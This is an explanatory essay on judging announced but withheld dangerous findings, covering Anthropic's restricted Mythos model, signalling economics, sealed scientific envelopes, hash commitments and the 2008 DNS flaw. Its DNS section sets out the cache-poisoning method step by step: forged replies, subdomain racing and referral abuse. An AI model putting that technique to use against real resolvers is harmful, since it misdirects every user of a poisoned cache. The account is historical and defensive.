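# Claims of Dangerous Findings Withheld from the Public: Doubt, Credibility and Ways to Check

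## What outsiders can infer from a claim they cannot check

A withheld finding is a result that someone announces without the details others would need to check it. Security researchers do this when they discover a flaw in software that millions of people use, because a full description would also show attackers how to exploit it. AI companies do it with models whose abilities they consider too dangerous for general sale. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because one side has evidence that the other needs but cannot see. Customers, journalists, officials and rival researchers have to decide how much to believe, even though an invented claim can look just like a true one to them.

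On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. The card ran to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The model finds security flaws in software and writes working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their products first. Everyone else heard about thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often the model flagged sound code as broken.

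### Five claims in one sentence

"We found something too dangerous to share" packs together five claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The finding exists. The speaker has an actual result in hand, as opposed to a hunch or a plan.
2. It works as described. An attack that succeeds once in a laboratory may fail against real systems.
3. It is new. Other people, including criminals, may already know it or have tools that would produce it.
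4. It is dangerous. A working, original result can still be hard to misuse, or do little damage.
5. Secrecy does more good than harm. Keeping the details back slows attackers, but it also slows the people who could have built defences.

The Mythos announcement did better on some of these points than on others. Naming a specific bug in a specific operating system is decent evidence that the finding exists. Whether the model works as described depends partly on its false alarms, and Schneier and Lie noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible bugs in code that has already been fixed. On novelty, the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. The danger depends on who has the model, because if it reports many useless findings along with the real ones, its user still needs an expert to tell them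 apart. On secrecy, Schneier and Lie wanted wider access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control, which fifty large companies cannot cover. One of their readers objected that professors would share the model with their graduate students.

A listener who gives each of the five claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the combined chance is 33 per cent. So two people can agree on four of the five claims and still argue bitterly about whether the announcement is "hype".

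### What a claimant stands to gain and lose

How far to trust a claim depends on what the speaker gains from being believed. The obvious gain is attention, which may bring customers. In *This Was Not What I Had In Mind*, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2008) warned reporters that people would lie to them for money. He had just announced a serious internet flaw himself while withholding how it worked, a practice known as partial disclosure. He reasoned that such an announcement makes sense only as a call to action. If the action is to buy a new gadget, the seller profits from every extra week before the details come out. A reader of his post added that conference organisers sell more tickets, consultants impress their clients, and the finder can list the discovery on a CV.

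An AI company can also hope that investors will take "too dangerous to sell" to mean "far ahead of the competition", and that lawmakers who believe in the danger will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. An honest company would get the same benefits, so pointing to a motive, the most common argument in these disputes, does little to show whether the claim is true.

Withholding a finding can also hurt whoever claims to have it. A company that shelves a product forgoes its sales, and "scary announcements are bad for sales" anyway, as one reader of Schneier on Security remarked. A researcher who waits may lose the credit for getting there first. When a commenter suggested that insiders had known of the flaws for years, Kaminsky replied bluntly that the rewards go to whoever discloses. The claimant's reputation also suffers if the details eventually come out and disappoint.

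Announcing a dangerous finding brings attention immediately, but a person who invents one loses reputation only if somebody later sees the evidence, so the safest claim to invent is one whose evidence stays secret for good.

### When talk alone can inform

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, but it can still carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her employer does not. Suppose Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and be miserable in it if she were less able. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim to be able whatever her ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

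A researcher who privately tells a software maker about a flaw is close to the first Sally, at least when no reward is offered, because a false report only wastes everyone's time. A company addressing its customers and investors is closer to the second Sally.

Most speakers have some interest in the truth and some in exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that such a speaker can convey only a range, never an exact value, and can convey more when the two sides want similar things. Suppose danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, listeners start out thinking every value equally likely, and the speaker always wants them to believe a value 0.1 above the truth. Exact reports would not work, because the speaker would add 0.1, listeners would subtract it, and the speaker would add more.

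Speakers can credibly use only two words, "minor" for findings below 0.3 and "serious" for findings above it. Listeners take the middle of each range as their estimate, 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". A speaker whose finding is exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so neither word is better for that speaker. Speakers with lower findings prefer "minor", and those with higher findings prefer "serious". Once speakers want to exaggerate by a quarter of the scale, listeners can no longer learn anything from either word.

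If a moderately biased speaker calls a finding "too dangerous to publish," outsiders can infer at best that the danger is in an upper range, but not where in that range.

Lying usually takes effort, such as faking results, or carries a risk, such as a fine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) added a deterrent of this kind to Sobel and Crawford's model. In the outcomes it studied, speakers inflate almost every claim and listeners discount for the inflation. Listeners apply the same discount to an accurate statement, so they underestimate the finding. At the top of the scale, speakers have no stronger claim left to make, so a catastrophic finding gets the same description as a merely bad one. A very strong deterrent keeps speakers close to the truth, but permanent secrecy weakens the deterrent by removing the chance of getting caught.

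### Acts that a false claimant could not afford

If a claim alone is weak evidence, an action may be stronger evidence. A costly signal is an act that would not be worth doing for someone whose claim was false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when such a signal works, using two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

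The less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones study if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, for instance, a less productive worker would net only 0.5 by studying and does better with the wage of 1 paid without education, while a more productive one nets 1.25 by studying. Education makes no one more productive in this example. It still separates the two groups perfectly, but only because it costs them different amounts, and if the costs were equal everyone would make the same choice.

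Schneier and Lie took Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as "evidence of seriousness". It is some evidence, but weaker than it looks, because Spence's condition requires a signal to cost honest senders less than dishonest ones. Withholding a model can do the reverse, since the owner of an extraordinary model gives up a great deal of money by shelving it, more than the owner of an ordinary model presented as extraordinary. However, the owner of a dangerous model also avoids the damage, lawsuits and blame that a release would bring, while the owner of a harmless one has none to avoid. Outsiders do not know the size of either effect, so they cannot tell which is larger.

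CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the costly signals available in AI into four kinds. A sender can tie its hands by making a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by spending on testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as those of continuing verification. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it bears up front and may recover over time, depending on what it does next.

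For a withheld finding, the most useful of these is probably a public promise to release the details on a fixed date. An honest claimant loses little by making it, while a false one faces public humiliation when the date arrives. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write about governments trying to reassure rival governments, but their main condition, that the penalty for breaking the promise must exceed what a deceiver expects to gain, also applies here. A start-up that will have raised its money before the date may decide the humiliation is worth it. They also warn that a sender's intentions can change before the promise is due. And some findings stay dangerous for so long that no honest claimant could name a date.

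### When silence counts against the speaker

A sceptic's natural reply to such a claim is "If they really had it, they would show it", and economists have proved something very similar. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold anything from none to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards for free. Buyers therefore take a label reading "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more, and by the same reasoning they take a box with no label to be empty.

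CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies the same reasoning to firms ranked by how good their news is. The firm with the best news discloses it. A silent firm now looks second best or worse, so the second-best firm discloses too, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that the buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information a seller withholds is very unfavourable.

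As Milgrom states, the proof requires that communication be costless and that the buyer be able to detect any withholding. The first condition holds for a count of apples, which harms nobody, but not for a working attack on a web browser, which any reader could use once it was published.

Suppose that publishing proof would make people believe the claimant, which the claimant values at 10, but would also do harm that the claimant weighs at 50. An honest claimant would withhold the proof, and a fraud would have none to publish. Listeners therefore learn nothing from the missing proof, and have no reason to change how much they believed the claim after the announcement. If the harm were only 5, an honest claimant would publish, and missing proof would count against the claim, as the sceptic says. So the sceptic's reply is weakest against the most dangerous findings, provided that the claimant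 cares about the harm.

The unravelling argument still applies to anything a claimant could safely show. A false-alarm rate does not tell anyone how to carry out an attack, and Schneier and Lie asked for mandatory publication of aggregate figures like this. When a company withholds such a number, listeners may reasonably suspect that it is unflattering. They should not be certain, because the argument also requires them to know that the company has the number. From outside, a company that never measured the rate looks the same as one that measured it and disliked the result.

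Grossman also considered qualities that are impractical to explain or verify. A doctor would need to give a patient years of medical training to convey his contribution to the study of ulcers. He could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but "best" is so vague that the claim is almost impossible to check. "Too dangerous to release" is vague in the same way. In such cases, Grossman relied on later events that anyone can observe. For example, a buyer cannot judge how well a factory built a car, but can see whether it breaks down.

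One reader of Schneier on Security argued that there was no evidence for the Mythos claims because he saw no flood of critical repairs. Looking for repairs is a good test, but he applied it only ten days after the announcement. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a set delay, so many repairs would not yet have appeared even if every claim were true.

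### How far an announcement should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts these considerations on one scale. The figures here are purely illustrative. Before any announcement, a listener thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain laboratory has a real finding, meaning one that exists and works as described. A laboratory with a real finding would announce it with probability 0.9. A laboratory without one would make the same announcement with probability 0.3, out of error or ambition. Then

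P(real, given the announcement) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

Suppose that 20 of 100 laboratories have a real finding and 18 of those announce it. Of the 80 with no finding, 24 announce one anyway. Only 18 of the 42 announcements are true, so hearing one raises the listener's belief that a laboratory has a real finding from 20% to about 43%, which is still below one half.

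If some announcements turn out to be false, listeners may come to think that a laboratory with no finding would announce one with probability 0.6. The 24 false announcements then become 48, and belief after an announcement reaches only 18 / 66, or 0.27. The 18 honest laboratories have the same findings and use the same words as before, but they lose 16 percentage points of belief because of what others did. To get back to 0.43, they would need further evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Kaminsky had this damage in mind when he wrote that a partial disclosure stakes every security researcher's credibility. At a probability of 0.9, the announcement would be equally likely whether or not the laboratory had a finding, so belief would stay at 0.2 and the listener would learn nothing, like the employer in Sally's case.

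A jump from 0.3 to 0.6 is large for one false alarm. If the listener's 0.3 came from ten earlier laboratories that had nothing to announce, three of which made an announcement anyway, one more false announcement would make it four out of eleven, and belief in the next claim would fall from 0.43 to 0.38. The full jump after a single case requires a listener with hardly any history to go on, which fairly describes most people hearing about a secret AI result. Experiments would be needed to measure how strongly real audiences react, but doubt does carry over from one claim to the next. Another reader of Schneier on Security dismissed the Mythos claim as marketing and cited as precedent OpenAI's similar statement about its GPT-2 model seven years earlier.

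An outside reviewer can fix much of this problem. The *New Palgrave* dictionary's entry on *Cheap Talk* lists advice from additional experts as one remedy for a biased expert. If a reviewer who sees the secret evidence approves 95 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, about 17 of the 18 true announcements pass, along with two or three of the 24 false ones. Approval then raises listeners' belief in a claim from 0.43 to 0.88, or from 0.27 to 0.78 if earlier false alarms have made them more doubtful. Rejection lowers belief from 0.43 to 0.04, so a claimant with no evidence has a strong reason to refuse review.

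Nearly all of that gain comes from the reviewer's strictness with false claims. If a friendly reviewer approves 60 per cent of them, approval raises the probability only from 0.43 to 0.54. Approval of the evidence also does not cover everything in the original sentence. A listener may give the finding itself a probability of 0.88 and accept that it is new and dangerous, but see only a 0.5 probability that secrecy does more good than harm. That listener should give the whole claim a probability of 0.44.

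## Sealed deposits and cryptographic commitments

Even without an outside reviewer, a claimant can rule out one kind of cheating, which is announcing a discovery and deciding later what it was. Scientists found ways to rule this out long before computers, mostly because they wanted credit for results they were not ready to share.

### Anagrams

In July 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through his telescope and thought he saw a small companion on either side. He wanted to keep observing without losing his claim to be first, so he sent other astronomers a string of 37 letters, "smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras". A few months later he gave the solution, *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi* ("I have observed that the highest planet is threefold"), and anyone could check that the letters matched.

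Johannes Kepler had not waited for the solution. Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* explains that he expected Mars to have two moons because the Earth had one and Jupiter was then known to have four. He rearranged the letters into *salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a greeting to the twin offspring of Mars. The Latin is clumsy, but it uses all 37 letters. Kepler also misread Galileo's next anagram, about the phases of Venus, as a message about a red spot on Jupiter, according to Italian Journal's *Men Who "See" Stars*.

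A less honest Galileo could have waited to see which planet turned out to have companions, then revealed whichever sentence suited him. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers found in 1877. Galileo thought Saturn was threefold, but Astronomy's *July 30, 1610* (2026) recounts that he had actually seen its rings. His anagram is good evidence of what he believed in the summer of 1610, but it doesn't tell us whether he was right about Saturn.

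The English scientist Robert Hooke published a tidier version in 1676, with the letters of his sentence in alphabetical order, "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he explained that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that the force of a spring grows in proportion to how far it stretches. Those 14 letters have about 1.2 billion possible arrangements, but a rival who already suspected the law could write his guess in Latin, sort the letters and see whether they matched.

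### Sealed envelopes in Paris and London

A sealed envelope gives rivals no scrambled text to decode. Since 1735 the French Academy of Sciences has let anyone lodge a *pli cacheté*, a sealed and signed envelope that the author can later withdraw or ask the Academy to open. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both presided over the commission in charge of the envelopes, described the collection in Pour la Science (2013). The Academy had received more than 18,000 by 2012. Few depositors asked to have theirs opened, apparently because they wanted the envelope only as insurance against a rival, and no rival came forward. Since 1976 the commission has opened the remaining envelopes once they are 100 years old.

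Most of the deposits were harmless, but in 1939 the Academy received some on nuclear physics. Early that year, teams in Paris and New York learned that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, so one split might set off others in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared a German bomb and wanted physicists to stop publishing. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes the plan that Szilard and his friends cabled to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in four countries would exchange the manuscripts privately. The date a journal received a paper would settle who had been first, so nobody would lose credit by keeping quiet.

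Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, turned the plan down. He doubted that everyone would comply, needed published results to raise money for nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. War changed the team's practice within months. Delime (2022), drawing on the archives, recounts that the three men deposited envelope number 11,620 on 30 October 1939. They had concluded that a uniform mixture of natural uranium and hydrogen almost certainly could not sustain a growing chain reaction. They also listed ways around the problem: enrich the uranium in its rare form, uranium-235, keep the uranium apart from the material that slows the neutrons, or replace ordinary water with heavy water.

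The Academy opened the envelope in August 1948, at Kowarski's insistence. *French atomic reactor* (Europhysics News, 2009) describes how the first French reactor started up that December, using uranium oxide and heavy water. The physicists had been right, but Enrico Fermi had already run a reactor in Chicago in 1942. Kowarski had derived a formula in 1939 for predicting whether a chain reaction would grow, but most of the literature credits it to Fermi because the French published nothing about it during the war.

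Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in June 1940 with France's stock of heavy water and continued their work at Cambridge. British physicists, including James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, sent their papers to the Royal Society for safekeeping. The papers covered the parts of a reactor and a way to make plutonium. In the Royal Society's *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies*, dated 5 December 1940, an official confirms to the physicist Patrick Blackett that he has put a paper on the uranium nucleus in the safe. The Royal Society's *Original envelopes in which sensitive papers on nuclear fission were sealed* lists 13 brown envelopes labelled with their contents, depositor and date, some sealed with red wax.

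The Society agreed to keep the papers sealed "until conditions allow", according to its archivist, Mills (2018), in *Nuclear secrets*. The American government published an official account of the bomb project in August 1945, but the envelopes stayed shut until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox opened them for an anniversary of Chadwick's discovery. Neither the Paris nor the London deposit provoked accusations of hype, because the physicists had not announced that they were hiding anything and the public had no claim to doubt.

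Long secrecy can also be a serious loss for the depositor. Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy an envelope from the front in February 1940. It contained work on how a randomly moving particle spreads out over time. He died that June, and the Academy opened the envelope only in 2000, with his brother's consent. By then other mathematicians, above all Kiyosi Itô in Japan, had built much of the same theory without him. *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin* (Bru and Yor, 2002) contains a translation of the main results and a discussion of their importance.

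### A published code in place of an envelope

With a sealed envelope, outsiders have to trust the institution not to lose it, peek inside or let the author swap the contents. A hash commitment removes most of that trust. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. The claimant does the following:

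1. Write the finding down in a final document, m.
2. Pick a long random number, r, and keep it secret along with the document.
3. Compute c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and publish c.
4. Later, publish r and m, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

A good commitment must be binding, meaning the claimant cannot find a different document that also matches c. Kepler accidentally showed that Galileo's anagram failed this test. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding any two matching documents by trial and error would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

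Some hash functions have weaknesses that make the search far quicker. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger used MD5, an old hash function, to publish a code as their "prediction" of the next American presidential election. They had prepared twelve documents, each naming a different winner, and all twelve produced that code. A commitment meant to last as long as the Royal Society's envelopes would therefore need renewing, which the claimant can do by hashing the same document with a newer function and publishing the new code before anyone breaks the old function.

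The random number also needs a fixed length. Otherwise, a claimant who wrote r and m one after the other could hash "123 flaws" and later present either r = 12 with "3 flaws" or r = 1 with "23 flaws".

A commitment should also be hiding, which means that nobody can learn anything about m from c before the claimant opens the commitment. The secret value r serves this purpose. Suppose a researcher commits to one sentence that names a program and the type of flaw in it. With 10,000 likely programs and 50 types of flaw, there are only 500,000 possible sentences. If the researcher hashed the sentence alone, an attacker with a laptop could hash every candidate in about a second and find the match, just as Hooke's rival could have checked a guess by sorting its letters. If the researcher also includes a secret 256-bit r, the attacker has to guess that too, from 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. A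 long technical report is harder to guess than a sentence, but one that follows a standard form may be more predictable than its author thinks, and adding r takes almost no effort.

### Who vouches for the date

A company could publish a hash on its website today and falsely date it to last year. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, much as the Academy does with its envelopes. Such a service would see all its customers' secrets and need a lot of storage. If customers send only a hash, the service never sees the document and has almost nothing to store, but a bribed employee could still change the date.

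Their answer was to link the certificates. Each one contains the date, the customer's hash and a code computed from the previous certificate. Suppose the service issues certificates to Alice on Monday, Bob on Tuesday and Carol on Wednesday, then takes money to insert another document dated Tuesday. Carol already holds a certificate whose code depends on Bob's, and a new entry between them would change that code. The service would have to persuade Carol and every later customer to accept a replacement.

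Haber and Stornetta also proposed using the hash to select which other customers must sign the date, so that a cheat could not choose accomplices. Surety, a company that grew out of their work, later used the classified pages of *The New York Times* to publish a weekly code covering all its certificates. Anyone wanting to change the record would have had to alter the copies of the newspaper in every library.

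### What an opened commitment proves

Once the claimant opens a commitment that someone else has timestamped, everyone can be confident that this exact text existed by that date and has not changed since, but this does not show that the text is true, new or dangerous.

René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced in 1903 that he had found a new radiation, which he called N-rays. Scientists published more than 300 articles on the subject in three years. N-rays did not exist. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory, he secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Carosella and Buser point out that Blondlot had deposited sealed envelopes before four of his announcements. Opening them would have proved when he made his claims, but not that the claims were true.

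A sealed deposit alone also cannot show that a result was new. Someone has to check what others knew at the time. On 20 July 1869, Louis Pasteur read an Austrian team's new paper on a silkworm disease, and six days later he deposited a point-by-point rebuttal "to rule out any debate over priority". The deposit's date is genuine, but the Austrians had published first.

A sealed deposit may not show that a finding is dangerous, because the text may leave out the hardest step. In 1901 Charles Bertolus, from Saint-Étienne, deposited a proposal to replace the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals such as tungsten. Manufacturers later adopted the idea, but he did not mention the main difficulty, drawing a brittle metal into fine wire. A document describing an attack on a power grid could have a similar gap and still have a valid timestamp.

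Before a commitment is opened, outsiders have even less evidence to judge. A code computed from a blank page looks just like one computed from a working attack and is as easy to publish, so the code alone doesn't show that the claimant has found anything. A commitment helps more when the claimant also promises to open it on a fixed date. Without a commitment, a laboratory that bluffs in April and makes a real discovery in September could present it in December as the finding it announced in April. A commitment timestamped in April prevents this. To persuade anyone before December, the laboratory would need something else, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

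### A hundred guesses, three revealed

Suppose a forecaster commits to 100 separate guesses, each with a 3 per cent chance of coming true. A year later, three have come true. The forecaster opens those three and says nothing about the other 97. All three pass every step of verification because the codes match, the dates are right and nobody has altered a word.

An audience that believes there were only three guesses, each with a 3 per cent chance of being right, will be impressed, because the chance of getting all three right by luck is about 1 in 37,000. But someone who makes 100 such guesses has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least three right. The trick also works for more elaborate predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a person who commits to each set in a separate document is certain to have one with every answer correct, and can open only that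 one.

Selective opening can mislead people even when every depositor is honest. When an insect called phylloxera was destroying French vineyards in the nineteenth century, many people deposited remedies with the Academy, most of them fanciful. According to Carosella and Buser, at most one deposit proposed the remedy that worked, which was to graft French vines onto resistant American plants. If such a depositor had been the only one to request an opening, the public would have seen a single envelope with the right answer and no sign of the rest.

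The best protection is a complete public list of commitments under the claimant's own name, including failed and withdrawn ones. Anthropic (2026) follows this rule for the software flaws its models find, and never removes a code from its list. Readers can then see that a forecaster with three successes in 100 entries has a success rate of 3 per cent. He could still keep a second list in secret and produce it if it did better, so listeners should ignore any commitment that was not on the public list from the start. His name also has to be on the list from the start, because otherwise he could run fifty lists under different pseudonyms and reveal his name only on the best one.

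Someone other than the list's owner needs to timestamp it, or the owner could add a correct "prediction" after the event. Each commitment also needs a deadline for opening, with the agreed rule that listeners will count it as a failure if it stays sealed. Otherwise the owner could keep the 97 wrong guesses hidden indefinitely by claiming they are too sensitive to reveal.

The deadline has to be a specific and reasonably close date. The Royal Society's envelopes, sealed "until conditions allow", stayed closed for 62 years after the war in Europe ended, and the Academy's 100-year limit expires too late for any depositor to be embarrassed. If a finding may still be dangerous when the date arrives, the claimant can name an outside expert in advance to open the document in private and report whether it contains what the claimant announced.

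## The 2008 DNS flaw: doubted, confirmed in private, then leaked

On 8 July 2008, Dan Kaminsky announced a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find each other on the internet. He promised to explain it on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and until then he would convince doubters only in private. The details leaked 13 days after the announcement, and everyone could then compare his claims with the flaw itself.

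### How cache poisoning works

DNS turns a name such as www.example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Most people rely on a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for an internet provider's customers. When a name is new to the resolver, it sends a query to one of the 13 root servers, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the server for example.com, which supplies the address. The resolver stores the answer in a cache for a set period, often a day, and gives it to every customer who requests that name.

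An attacker who plants a false address in the cache misdirects all those customers at once. Their browsers show the right name but connect to the wrong machine, and their email can end up there too. To plant the address, the attacker prompts a lookup, for instance with a web page that contains an image hosted at example.com, then sends the resolver forged replies that appear to come from the real server. Every query carries a 16-bit transaction number (65,536 possible values), and the resolver accepts the first reply that repeats it. The real server can copy the number from the query, but the attacker has to guess it before the real reply arrives.

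Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, gave the example of an attacker who sends 100 forged replies, each with a different number, that arrive before the real one. The chance of winning that race is 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15 per cent. Over n races, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)<sup>n</sup>, which reaches one half at about 450 races. An attacker who lost a race used to have to wait before trying again, because the resolver stored the true address and sent no new query for that name until the address expired. At one race a day, the attacker would need about 15 months to have an even chance of winning.

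Kaminsky found a way to race again at once and still capture the name he wanted:

1. The attacker gets the resolver to look up a name that does not exist, such as 1.example.com. The cache holds no answer, so the resolver has to send a query to example.com's real server.
2. The attacker immediately sends 100 forged replies.
3. If none of them matches in time, the attacker moves on to 2.example.com, then 3.example.com, without waiting for anything to expire.
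4. The forged replies do not contain an address for the non-existent name. They are referrals, which direct the resolver to www.example.com for the answer and helpfully include an address for it. That address belongs to the attacker.

When one forgery gets through, the resolver stores the false address for www.example.com, even if it already had the true one. Attackers in the 1990s had used a cruder version, putting addresses for unrelated sites into their replies, until resolvers began to ignore any address outside the domain they were looking up. Kaminsky's false address is inside that domain, so it passes the check. *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008) described the method as two old attacks combined so that each defeats the defense against the other.

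In his own tests, Kaminsky could poison a cache in about ten seconds. Ten seconds is plausible for 450 races, which need only 45,000 forged replies.

The patch gave the attacker a second number to guess. Each query leaves the resolver through a numbered port, and the reply must return to the same one. Most resolvers had chosen a port at startup and kept it, so an attacker could discover it by getting the resolver to look up a name on the attacker's own server. The patched software picks a new port at random for every query. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, put the number of usable ports at roughly 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384. With that many ports, an attack that had taken 450 races and ten seconds would take about 7.4 million races and 45 hours of continuous flooding.

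The patch made the attack slower and much easier to notice, but did not make it impossible. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, reported that the Linux programmer Evgeniy Polyakov poisoned a patched server in under ten hours over a very fast local network.

### Three months of secret repairs

Kaminsky came across the flaw early in 2008 while looking for a faster way to deliver video. He phoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used DNS server software. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky explained the problem in 20 seconds, and Vixie ran out of objections 20 seconds later. Vixie then told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone.

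On 19 March they contacted the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers. On 31 March engineers from 16 vendors met at Microsoft's headquarters. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the bug was. They chose random ports as the fix, partly because people who saw the change would not be able to tell what it was for. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors, first sending a survey without details of the flaw to find companies that had written their own DNS software.

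Microsoft, Cisco and many others released their patches together on 8 July. In a post reprinted as CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration*, Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw for about thirty days. He offered to share the stage at Defcon, another Las Vegas conference, with anyone who worked it out and told him privately. He admitted that his request was also selfish, because he did not want anyone to upstage him.

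### What the sceptics had to go on

The public now had patches, a list of affected products and strongly worded warnings from two organisations, neither of which explained how the attack worked. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) described several known weaknesses and said that recent research had combined them into "extremely effective exploitation techniques". US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, said that tools now existed that could reliably poison a domain of the attacker's choosing.

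Many specialists thought the flaw was already known. Bellovin (2008), in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, quoted a 1995 paper in which Vixie himself had warned, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix", that an attacker could try all the numbers. Hoffman (2008), in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, pointed to a draft internet standard on resisting forged replies that had been public since January 2007. He credited Kaminsky with getting the problem fixed, but not with finding it.

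Thomas Ptacek, of the security firm Matasano, wrote on Twitter that he doubted there was "really any meat" to the announcement. Dino Dai Zovi, another researcher, saw a lot of publicity and few details, and thought it looked like the work of someone with a vested interest. The announcement also came a month before a big conference talk, which added to the suspicion.

Gilmore (2008), in *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, recalled an earlier alarm, when experts had told network operators to trust them and quickly deploy a protection for BGP, the system that networks use to exchange routes. He said the protection had caused years of downtime, although the supposed attack had never caused any. He still agreed that operators should act this time, because he thought the DNS problem was worse and the fix was less likely to break things.

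These suspicions were reasonable, because everything the public could see, including the patch, fitted the weakness Vixie had described 13 years earlier. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, had built random ports into his DNS program in 2000, and others had recommended them since.

The best evidence for Kaminsky's claim was that rival companies had acted together. In *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS* (McMillan, 2008), David Dagon of Georgia Tech, whom Kaminsky had briefed, argued that the world's DNS vendors would not have "patched and announced in unison for no reason". Patching takes engineering time, and a mistake in DNS software can cut customers off from the internet. A researcher with an unfounded claim would have had to convince engineers at 16 companies, all of whom would have preferred to avoid the work. The engineers had heard the claim in the same room, so theirs were not 16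 independent opinions, but they then had three months to find an error in it.

Dagon's argument is strong evidence that the danger was real. It is much weaker evidence that the finding was new, because the vendors might have shipped the same patch if somebody had embarrassed them into fixing the old weakness. "Assume I found nothing!" Kaminsky wrote, suggesting that people treat the whole affair as a stunt to get earlier warnings taken seriously. Administrators could safely ignore the question of novelty when deciding whether to install the patch, but it mattered a great deal to colleagues deciding whether he deserved the headlines.

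Austria's national emergency team reasoned much as Dagon did. Lendl and Kaplan (2008) wrote in *Patching Nameservers* that they had no details either, but that the unprecedented coordination and the language of the advisories forced them to assume DNS was in grave danger. They told Austrian operators to patch as soon as possible.

Others found this kind of evidence hard to use. Bejtlich (2008), in *Re: Speculation*, wrote that people who advise managers "cannot tell our executives 'trust Dan'", because they have to weigh costs against benefits. The fix did have drawbacks, since some corporate firewalls rewrote the port numbers and undid the protection. Vixie (2008), in *Re: Speculation*, answered that nobody had to rely on Kaminsky alone, because a group of DNS experts had heard the details, cursed aloud and lent their names to the warning. Vixie was a good witness because the announcement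 embarrassed the makers of DNS software, himself included, but executives who had never heard of Kaminsky had probably never heard of Vixie either.

### A critic changes his mind

On 9 July Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi in a conference call and convinced them both. Ptacek retracted his doubts the same day and told McMillan, "He has the goods." He conceded that the attack built on earlier research, but said that Kaminsky had made it far easier to carry out than anyone had expected.

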